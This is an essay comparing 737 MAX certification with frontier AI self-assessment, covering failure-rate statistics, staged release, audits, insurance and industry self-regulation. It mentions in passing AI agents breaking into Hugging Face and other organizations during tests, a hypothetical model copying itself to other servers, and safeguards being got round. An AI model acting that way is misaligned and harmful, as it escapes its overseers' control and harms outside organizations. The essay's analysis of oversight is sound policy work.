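The 737 MAX complicates Downer's account. It was the twelfth derivative of a design that had been in service for half a century, which made it about as restrained as a new airliner can be. But none of that service included the MAX's version of MCAS. Downer writes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define a light modification. He attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than to a reasonable false belief.

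### The main reply: assurance before service

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) offers a rival explanation that gives more credit to the checks made before service, though it does not address Downer directly. It begins with a puzzle about DO-178C, the aviation software standard. The standard sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for software where a failure would be minor. Most of these concern documents and code, and meeting them doesn't measure how often the software fails, so it is unclear what the extra objectives achieve.

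Their answer is that the extra work makes engineers more confident that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Let p be the probability that it has none, and f the chance of a failure on any one flight if it does have one. Then:

Chance of n flights without a failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)ⁿ

The second part shrinks towards zero as the flights add up, but p stays the same. If the checks justify 99 percent confidence that there is no fault, the chance that the whole fleet completes its lifetime without a failure is at least 99 percent, however many flights that means.

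Early service then resolves much of the remaining doubt. A new airliner enters service in small numbers, so the regulator initially needs confidence in only the first six months or so. If those months go well, they give the regulator confidence in the next six, when the fleet is larger. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

Suppose the checks justify 90 percent confidence that there is no fault, and a fleet then completes some number of flights without a failure. The formula gives at least a 97 percent chance that the fleet will complete the same number again without a failure, even under the worst assumption about f. Without any confidence from the checks, the chance is much lower. Thomas cites a rule of thumb from Bev Littlewood, one of the theory's three authors, that after n hours without a failure, there is about a 50 percent chance of a failure in the next n hours.

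The weak point of this account is p. Rushby and colleagues offered the account as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers what values of p they would give. Three years earlier, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had complained that there was little hard evidence that the recommended practices work. *The Efficacy of DO-178B* found that, up to 2014, nobody had ascribed the loss of a jet in passenger service to a software failure. That record is encouraging, but it also fits Downer's explanation. Rushby himself, in a passage quoted there, suggests that the industry's experience and conservatism may have helped.

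The MCAS software did what Boeing had specified, but the specification was dangerous. A high p for the code would not have prevented either crash, so any useful value of p has to cover the requirements too.

Innovative restraint also can't be the whole explanation, because aviation has adopted some large changes. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) credits safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with helping the industry cope with composite materials. It says the same practice is "proving hard to adapt at sufficient pace" to AI.

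Downer and his rivals disagree about how much anyone can know about an airliner's safety on the day it enters service. Frontier AI is in a weak position on either view, because its designs change quickly and a developer could hardly claim 90 percent confidence that a model has no dangerous fault when users regularly find ways around its safeguards. If that prior confidence is close to zero, nearly all confidence in the model's safety has to come from use.

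### Fifty million hours in fifty days

AI models get far more use than aircraft. Suppose people use a new model for a million hours a day. In 50 days, about as long as a typical leader stays at the top of Epoch's index, the model would accumulate 50 million hours. A thousand airliners would need almost 17 years to fly that many hours. If the model didn't fail in that time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below 6 in 100 million hours.

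| Evidence | Failure-free use | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests of a new airliner | About 1,000 flights | 3 in 1,000 flights |
| 1,000 airliners for one year | 3 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| AI model used for a million hours a day for 50 days | 50 million hours | 6 in 100 million hours |
| The same model, if people notice only one failure in ten | 50 million hours | 6 in 10 million hours |
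| The same model, for an ability that 1% of the use involves | 500,000 hours | 6 in 1 million hours |
| Use needed to meet aviation's limit for catastrophic failures | 3 billion hours | 1 in 1 billion hours |

Fifty million hours provides a lot of evidence about common failures. A fault that appeared once in 100,000 hours would turn up about ten times a day. If it had visible effects, such as deleted files, customers would complain within hours. A developer can learn about such faults faster than any aircraft manufacturer can, and short release cycles do little harm to this kind of learning.

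A fault that occurs once in a billion hours would have only about a 5 percent chance of appearing in the same 50 days. Heavy use also makes the bound less reassuring, because a model that fails 6 times in 100 million hours would still fail about three times in the next 50 days. That would be acceptable if each failure spoiled an invoice, but not if each one shut down a hospital.

Delayed harm is a different problem, because observing a million people use a model for one day cannot show what a year of use does to anyone. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* makes a similar point about accelerated wear tests, which provide information only about the mechanisms that still work the same way when sped up. A person who became dependent on a chatbot over a year might have talked to four or five successive models, so it would be hard to say which of them caused the harm, and the developer might have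 retired some of them.

The arithmetic also assumes that each hour is an independent trial. A developer learns little more from a thousand people asking for help with similar emails than from a hundred. Users can also copy each other's methods, so once someone publishes a way around a safeguard, failures may arrive in a cluster after weeks without any. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who has certain doubts about independence can even lose confidence in a system as successes accumulate. One possible explanation is that a very long run of successes may suggest that the tests were all alike.

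### Carrying experience over to a new version

Developers rarely build a model from scratch, so discarding everything they learned from the last one would be too strict. Researchers working on self-driving cars face the same problem, because the software changes while the cars are in use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using a car's safe operation before a change as evidence of its safety afterwards. These methods require a justification for assuming that the change was an improvement.

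*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives an example that shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose that 90 percent of newly certified airliner types have an accident rate of no more than 1 in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent have a rate of 1 in 100. For a passenger who knows only that the type is new, the risk of an accident on a flight is about 0.1 × 1/100, or 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the bad types. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of how often certification fails.

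The same calculation applies to the model with 50 million clean hours. Suppose its developer is 90 percent sure that the next version is at least as safe, but thinks that a less safe version might fail once in 10,000 hours. The combined bound is 0.9 × 6/100,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000, or about 1 in 100,000 hours. That is nearly 170 times worse than the bound for the old version, and almost all of it comes from the 10 percent chance that the new version is less safe.

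That doubt is hardest to remove when a new version has new abilities. A version that refuses harmful requests more reliably may also be better at breaking out of a test environment, and the old version's record provides no evidence about an attack it could not carry out. Developers could make a more convincing case for applying past experience to a new model if they made separate claims about separate failures instead of calling the model safer overall.

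Staged release is the other remedy. For self-driving cars, researchers have linked the size of each stage to the amount of safe operation so far, much as Rushby and colleagues describe for airliners. The MAX fleet still had fewer than 400 aircraft two years after certification, whereas an AI company can give a model to millions of people on the first day, before any experience justifies that much exposure. Releasing to a few thousand users first would slow the company somewhat relative to its competitors, but would limit the damage from frequent, obvious faults. It would do little about rare faults, which may not appear until use is heavy.

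### Testing time and the shelf life of an audit

With so little time to learn from use, more depends on testing before release, and competition has shortened that too. In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. The newspaper did not name its sources. One person who had tested GPT-4 told it that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

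Under the voluntary federal scheme of June 2026, vetting could take up to a month. OpenAI took about as long, 25 days, to go from warning that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical threshold to confirming that it had. OpenAI had presumably started testing Astra before the warning, so the full testing time was longer.

A month of testing can still produce a lot of data. Running 1,000 copies of a model around the clock for 30 days would give a developer 720,000 hours. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheaper computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible, and that other doubts then mattered more, including whether the test could be trusted to recognize a failure. Those doubts matter even more for AI. If a test is unrealistic, running it thousands more times will not fix it, but an extra month might give testers time to think of a different one.

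Outside auditors face the same deadlines, and their findings can soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption behind it no longer holds. They also propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, with a new review after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for faster changes, such as shifts in a model's behaviour or settings.

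This fits AI much better than a yearly audit alone. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 within twelve weeks, so an annual audit of the kind Illinois will require from 2028 could miss the entire period when a model is the company's newest. A yearly audit can still reveal whether a company keeps its promises or ignores its own staff's warnings, because those habits continue from one model to the next.

With automatic expiry, it is difficult to decide when an assumption has failed. An AI company could misjudge the effect of a new tool or another round of training, as Boeing's engineers misjudged the effect of the MCAS redesign. The safest triggers would require no judgement, such as any change to the model's weights or to the list of systems it can reach. Even then, an expired finding does not by itself have the legal effect of an expired certificate, so the company could keep selling the model unless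 a law or contract prevented it.

### The case that speed makes AI safer

Speed also has a safety advantage. Boeing was still working on new MCAS software when the second aircraft crashed, 19 weeks after the first. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a filter, remove a tool or switch the model off for every customer within hours. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all customers after the government's order in June. Software fixes for robotaxis spread far faster than regulators could ground hundreds of 737 MAXs, according to Issues in Science and Technology, and investigators can find the cause of a failure more easily from the vehicles' cameras and logs than from a flight recorder on the seabed.

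The same article has evidence that fixing software quickly doesn't guarantee learning quickly. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Eight months later, a Waymo vehicle hit and hooked a metal barrier and scraped five parked cars as it tried to pull over. Waymo's cars also illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in one school year. These companies could update their software quickly, but no regulator required one company to check for a fault that another had found.

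A developer also has to notice a problem before it can fix it, and OpenAI took at least a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The fix then produces a changed model with no service record. Further training meant to stop one kind of misbehaviour can alter others, so a developer that patches within hours may have little time to find out what else it has changed. When the danger is urgent, switching off the affected feature is usually safer than retraining the model in a hurry.

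Neither option works for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The developer can publish a corrected version, but cannot make people install it or delete the old one, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. The European Commission may order a company to recall such a model, but a recall would not remove the copies already on other people's computers. Developers therefore need evidence about rare failures before release, when they have the least of it.

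Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't help when only the company uses the model. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal model. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason. A developer can stop an internal model as quickly as a public one, but there are no customers to report problems with it.

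## Whether the missing institutions strengthen or weaken the warning

Boeing assessed MCAS under a federal statute and a graded scale of hazards, in an industry with official investigators and public accident records, and two aircraft still crashed. An AI developer assesses its own models with far fewer such safeguards. The obvious inference is that if self-assessment failed under Boeing's conditions, it should fail more often under the developer's.

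### The hidden premise

Delegated aircraft certification failed even with the four supports. This suggests that voluntary AI safety frameworks, which lack them, will probably do worse, but only if the supports made failure less likely and did not help to cause it.

Three of the supports contributed something to the MAX crashes, and only the investigators seem not to have. According to Brookings, Boeing added MCAS as a workaround because a redesign would have triggered lengthy recertification and expensive pilot training. The law therefore gave Boeing a reason to make a large change look small. The hazard categories let Boeing skip two detailed studies once it had rated an MCAS failure as "major". The 737's good safety record reassured officials, and one FAA manager cited it when he defended his decision on the rudder cables.

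The argument holds as long as aviation's supporting institutions prevented more failures than they caused, and they probably did. Without certification rules, Boeing would have had no reason to disguise MCAS as an old function, but it would also have had no legal duty to assess the software, and its engineers would have faced the same deadline. After the second crash, the FAA used its legal authority to ground the fleet, which by its own estimate might have suffered about 15 more fatal crashes. There is no modern airliner industry without certification to compare this with, so the premise remains a judgement.

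The same supports may not do as much for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats aviation's mandatory reporting as a useful model but calls the analogy imperfect. AI capabilities change quickly, and people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. If an AI regulator would have only poor tests to work with, developers lose less by not having a regulator. The argument from the harder case can therefore indicate that AI self-assessment will be worse, but not how much worse.

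The argument also assumes that AI developers are under at least as much commercial pressure as Boeing was, which seems likely. Mark Thomas (2026) argues in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a developer that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Anthropic explained its retreat from unilateral commitments by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead". Boeing was profitable and had one main rival, whereas OpenAI spent about one and a half times its revenue on research and development in 2024, according to estimates cited in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025).

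### Trust without a certificate

The warning may be weaker for AI because the MAX's flaw spread through a certificate that others trusted. Airlines bought the aircraft because the FAA had approved it, and foreign regulators relied on the FAA's work when they allowed it into their airspace. Pilots trained from a manual that the FAA had agreed could leave out MCAS. A business that buys access to an AI model has no such approval to rely on, so it has more reason to test the model itself and limit what the model can reach.

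Developers do publish safety documents that could inspire similar trust. Besides their frameworks, they issue system cards, which describe how they tested a particular model and what they found. Unlike a certificate, a system card can include unfavorable findings. In its card for Mythos 5, for instance, Anthropic acknowledges that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. A careful reader can learn more from that than from a type certificate, which shows only that the design was approved. But a customer who knows only that a long safety report exists may assume that somebody independent has checked it. There is little direct evidence of how many customers make this assumption.

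Credit ratings show how a private opinion can come to be treated as an official one. Clark and Hadfield trace this history to 1909, when John Moody introduced letter grades for railroad bonds. Investors paid for the ratings and could ignore them. In the 1930s governments began to write ratings into financial rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds below a certain grade. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission tied brokers' capital requirements to the grades of a few approved agencies. Around the same time, bond issuers, rather than investors, began paying for the ratings.

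By 2008, many institutions could not buy a security unless it had a credit rating, which the legal scholar Frank Partnoy therefore calls a "regulatory license". The agencies still told courts that their ratings were mere opinions, and judges largely agreed. Investors therefore treated the ratings as official while the agencies bore little responsibility for mistakes. After the ratings failed that year, regulators found it very hard to stop using them because so many rules depended on them.

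AI frameworks are at an earlier stage of this history. California requires large developers to publish them, and the EU accepts its Code of Practice as one way to show compliance, but neither treats a framework as proof that a model is safe. If government buyers or insurers started treating frameworks as proof, they could acquire the authority of a certificate without a regulator's judgement behind them. For now, AI's lack of a certificate weakens this part of the warning.

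However, the benefit goes only to people who would have relied on the certificate. Everyone on the two MAX flights had boarded an aircraft that the FAA had approved. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems, so it was not relying on any assurance about them, and caution as a customer could not have helped.

### Whether a missing regulator is better than a captured one

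A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. Brookings cites Ali Bahrami as an example of the career ties that can encourage this. He went from the FAA to a trade group that advocated for Boeing, then back to the FAA as its head of aviation safety. Boeing's influence in Congress also helped it win more delegated authority in 2018. One argument is that AI developers cannot capture a regulator where none exists.

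A fully captured regulator would approve whatever a company submitted, so products would reach the market on the company's terms. Most frontier models in the United States already reach the market this way, without a regulator. A captured regulator would be worse than none if it gave products false credibility, wasted public money or kept smaller competitors out. False credibility is the same problem as unearned trust in a certificate. The other two are reasons to limit a regulator's cost and scope, but none of the three makes a developer's judgement of its own model more reliable.

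The FAA was also never completely captured. Some of its engineers objected to parts of the MAX's design, and after the crashes it took back inspections it had delegated. An agency with legal powers and dissenting staff can recover its independence, and investigators can find the dissenters' written objections.

Developers can still influence whoever takes the place of a missing regulator. Clark and Hadfield cite research on the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which recovered from damage to its reputation by giving more optimistic ratings than its competitors. An AI auditor that a developer can choose and replace would face a similar temptation.

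### One failure in a long record

Airliners had a very good safety record during decades of delegation, so the MAX alone is weaker evidence against delegation than critics suggest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1 in 20 new airliner types has a fatal design flaw that certification misses if delegation is sound, and 1 in 5 does if it is unsound. An observer initially considers sound and unsound delegation equally likely.

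If the observer considers only the MAX, the odds that delegation is unsound rise from even to 4 to 1 (0.20 ÷ 0.05), which means 80 percent confidence. If the observer instead considers ten types, of which only the MAX had such a flaw, each of the other nine counts slightly in favor of delegation, because a type is a little more likely to be free of such a flaw if delegation is sound (0.95 against 0.80). The odds become 4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95)⁹, or about 0.85, so the nine successes slightly outweigh the failure and the observer ends up 46 percent confident that delegation is unsound.

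This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the MAX discredits delegation in general. It does little to defend voluntary AI frameworks, because aviation built its record with all four supports in place. The record shows that company employees can judge designs well when a regulator can overrule them and investigators study their mistakes. An AI company that follows its own framework operates under different conditions, so it can't cite aviation's record in its own favor.

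Much of the record also predates the 2005 rule that created ODA. Companies have managed their own certification units for a shorter period, which includes the certification of the 737 MAX.

### Customers, insurers and outside researchers

AI developers answer to other people besides regulators, including their customers. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, distinguishes product accidents, which harm a company's customers, from accidents that harm outsiders. Competition gives a company a stronger reason to prevent product accidents than the other kind, because customers who get hurt, or fear that they will be, can buy from someone else.

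Trout counts a fatal crash from a manufacturing defect as a product accident, so Boeing faced the kind of harm that markets punish best. Brookings reports two further reasons why some analysts expected manufacturers to be penalized for poor safety: it tends to lead to crashes soon, and thorough investigations establish who was responsible. Boeing cut corners despite these incentives.

Customers can put real pressure on AI developers to fix everyday faults. Trout notes that a developer whose models stopped inventing facts would gain a large advantage over its rivals. But customers have much less influence over harm to outsiders. Trout's example is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. Trout gave that example in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

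Insurers could help more, because they have to pay for the harm. An insurer can inspect a company, require precautions and charge more if the company is careless. But insurance can also make a company less careful, since the insurer will cover the loss. It therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect.

Existing policies probably cover most of the small harms AI has caused so far, according to Trout, although insurers have begun to add AI exclusions. Catastrophes are largely uninsured. Standard policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any one claim. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total.

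Mark Thomas finds limits even in the industries that people cite as models for AI insurance. Private insurers offer a nuclear plant only $500 million of cover, less than the $750 million to $2 billion available for a single airliner. Cyber insurers had little effect on their customers' security for decades, but they have improved it in recent years, mainly by requiring familiar measures such as prompt software updates and a second check at login. An insurer can require similar precautions from an AI developer, but it can't require a proven defence against a danger that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

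Trout thinks insurers could still become an effective check on frontier AI if the government required developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialized insurer. So the check Trout has most hope for would depend on a new law.

The threat of damages also deters a company less if it could never pay them. Trout expected this to be the main problem in frontier AI, then concluded that the race for market share matters more. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

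Outside researchers are the most promising of these checks. Anyone with an account can probe a public AI model, look for ways around its safeguards and publish the results, whereas no university could buy a 737 MAX and feed false readings to its sensors. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) therefore goes too far in calling developers' own reports the only source of accountability. Its description is much more accurate for models that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

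### Voluntary safety work in aviation and nuclear power

Some voluntary schemes have worked well in dangerous industries. In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power. They conclude that voluntary initiatives can play an important part in AI safety because companies have expertise and resources that can help with new risks. They make five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators.

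The consortia in question include the Frontier Model Forum, through which leading developers coordinate their work on risk. A consortium differs from a company that judges its own product because its members can learn from each other's mistakes and have to explain themselves to their peers if they ignore a shared standard. Evidence in favour of consortia is therefore only indirect evidence that OpenAI can judge its own models.

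Aviation's voluntary schemes have operated alongside a regulator, so it also matters whether their successes depended on one. The FAA's *Air Carrier Roundtable Readout* lists the Commercial Aviation Safety Team among the regular forums in which the agency meets the industry. The airline association IATA runs a voluntary safety audit, IOSA, that began as a way for airlines to check the partners whose flights they sell. When the NTSB asked IATA about the audit in 2010, IATA adviser Jim Anderson replied that it was "nothing more than a tool" to complement what regulators do by law, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

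Nuclear power is a better test because its self-regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), does not answer to the government. The industry founded INPO after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. Federal regulation and insurance had both failed to prevent that accident, as Mark Thomas points out, so a regulator was evidently not enough. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to license and inspect every plant after INPO was founded.

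At Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, the utility took INPO's criticism much more seriously after the NRC shut the plant down. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. A severe INPO report then helped to force out the utility's top executives.

Nuclear operators also had a financial reason to watch each other. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant exceeds that plant's private insurance. Aashish Reddy argues in a newsletter that this made each company a stakeholder in the others' safety. AI developers have no such obligation, so Anthropic would owe nothing for an accident at OpenAI. But a disaster at one AI company could bring strict laws or public hostility for all of them, which gives them some reason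 to cooperate. A company struggling to survive may still care more about its next release than about the industry's reputation.

Mark Thomas proposes making the Frontier Model Forum a supervised self-regulator, to supply the institutions that the nuclear and aviation schemes had. Congress would require large developers to join, and a federal agency would approve the Forum's rules. His model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms under SEC oversight. FINRA has had serious failures, including failing to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud, but Thomas expects that a dozen AI companies would be easier to watch. The Forum currently has no legal authority, and xAI is not a member.

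### The market-based defence

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, has published a quite different account of the MAX that blames official approval. It argues that people differ in how much risk they will accept, and that markets can serve all of them because some firms sell products with strong evidence of safety and others sell cheaper products without it. Private certifiers already provide such evidence for electrical goods and kosher food. If buyers think the government has approved everything on sale, firms have less reason to prove their own products are better.

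Its example is the discovery of lead paint on toys imported from China. Toy suppliers asked the government for more regulation rather than offering safer toys at a higher price. Regulation spared parents from comparing one company's safety with another's.

On this account, regulation survives because delegation makes it cheap and weak. A regulator that checked every design decision would cost too much. It would also demand more safety than the public wants to pay for, because people criticize regulators only when something goes wrong. The public therefore got something close to an unregulated market in aircraft, and Boeing avoided the scrutiny it would have faced if everyone had known how weak the regulation was.

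This fits some of the facts about the MAX very well, since few passengers knew how much of the certification work Boeing's own staff had done. But being more suspicious would not have helped them learn about MCAS. Boeing did not explain how the software worked even to airlines, which are expert buyers with a great deal to lose. A private certifier would have needed the same test results that Boeing kept from the FAA and would have had no legal power to demand them.

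The argument is even harder to apply to the most serious AI risks, because the person who chooses the product may not be the one in danger. A company can reasonably accept a cheaper model that makes more mistakes in its own invoices, but a hospital can't choose which model a criminal uses to attack it.

Mark Thomas notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation. A free-market critic might compare them to the toy suppliers and suspect that they want the government to vouch for their products. Thomas thinks they need rules that stop competitors from undercutting them on safety. Both explanations could be true. RAND examined seven US security compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It questions whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure, but also warns that overly strict security rules could limit innovation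 and keep out small firms.

### The effect on each part of the warning

The missing institutions affect each part of the warning differently. The table lists late correction (the delay between a failure and an effective response) separately because the FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash.

| Part of the warning | No approving authority | No common hazard scale | No official investigator | No full public record |
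|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Strengthened: company leaders can approve a release alone | Strengthened: a company can pick thresholds that suit its plans | Strengthened: a company can keep awkward questions out of a review | Strengthened: hidden failures cost a company fewer customers |
| Unequal knowledge | Strengthened: US officials have few rights to see test results | Unchanged: the developer may not understand the hazard either | Strengthened: the company still controls the evidence after a failure | Strengthened: outsiders can't compare failures with use |
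| Erosion of oversight | Weakened: there is less official oversight to erode, though promises can erode instead | Strengthened: a company can relax a threshold without breaking a common standard | Unchanged: the NTSB did not stop the FAA from delegating too much | Unchanged: a good record can breed complacency, and so can silence |
| Late correction | Strengthened: a reluctant company can often keep a model in use | Strengthened: no agreed level of risk requires withdrawal | Strengthened: a company may fix the wrong cause | Strengthened: other developers may repeat the mistake |

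The missing institutions are not equally important, so counting them would not show whether their absence strengthens or weakens the warning. The lack of an approving authority, for example, matters less in the EU, where the Commission can demand records and order a model's withdrawal. The lack of such an authority also removes one motive for secrecy, because a US developer with no approval to lose has less to gain from hiding a bad test result than Boeing did.

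Three things determine how much harm a bad self-assessment does: how likely it is to let a dangerous failure through, how long the failure goes unnoticed, and how long it takes to stop. If the harm continues at a steady rate until someone stops it, then:

Expected harm = chance of failure × harm per day × (days to discover + days to correct)

The argument from the harder case is about the chance of failure, which the comparison with Boeing indicates only roughly. AI developers have built more safety testing than any law required, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* acknowledges. But 70 percent of the machine-learning experts in a survey Trout cites wanted safety research to get more priority. The incidents of 2026 are more direct evidence than either. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ran tests in which their models broke into real organizations, so their judgement about containment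 was wrong at least some of the time. Those breaches did far less damage than the MAX crashes, and they don't show how well either company judges other dangers.

The missing institutions strengthen the warning most when it comes to discovering failures. Everyone knew about the Lion Air crash within hours, whereas OpenAI took at least a week to learn what its own agents had done. The FAA took 135 days to ground the MAX after that crash. The formula gives the same total for a harmful AI system that goes unnoticed for 134 days and is then stopped in one. The ability to switch a model off quickly therefore helps much less if nobody tells the developer that something is wrong.

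A developer can correct a problem quickly when it wants to, but forcing a reluctant developer to act is harder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* stated in April 2026 that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model. That is no longer true since the US export controls in June and the European Commission's new powers in August, but the export controls were improvised and the Commission has not yet ordered a withdrawal. A developer that disputes the danger could still keep a model in use for months while officials build a case.

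Some harm cannot be corrected, however fast the response. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, or if thieves copy its weights, switching the model off will not undo the damage. For such harm, only the chance of failure matters, and the comparison with Boeing is least informative about that chance.
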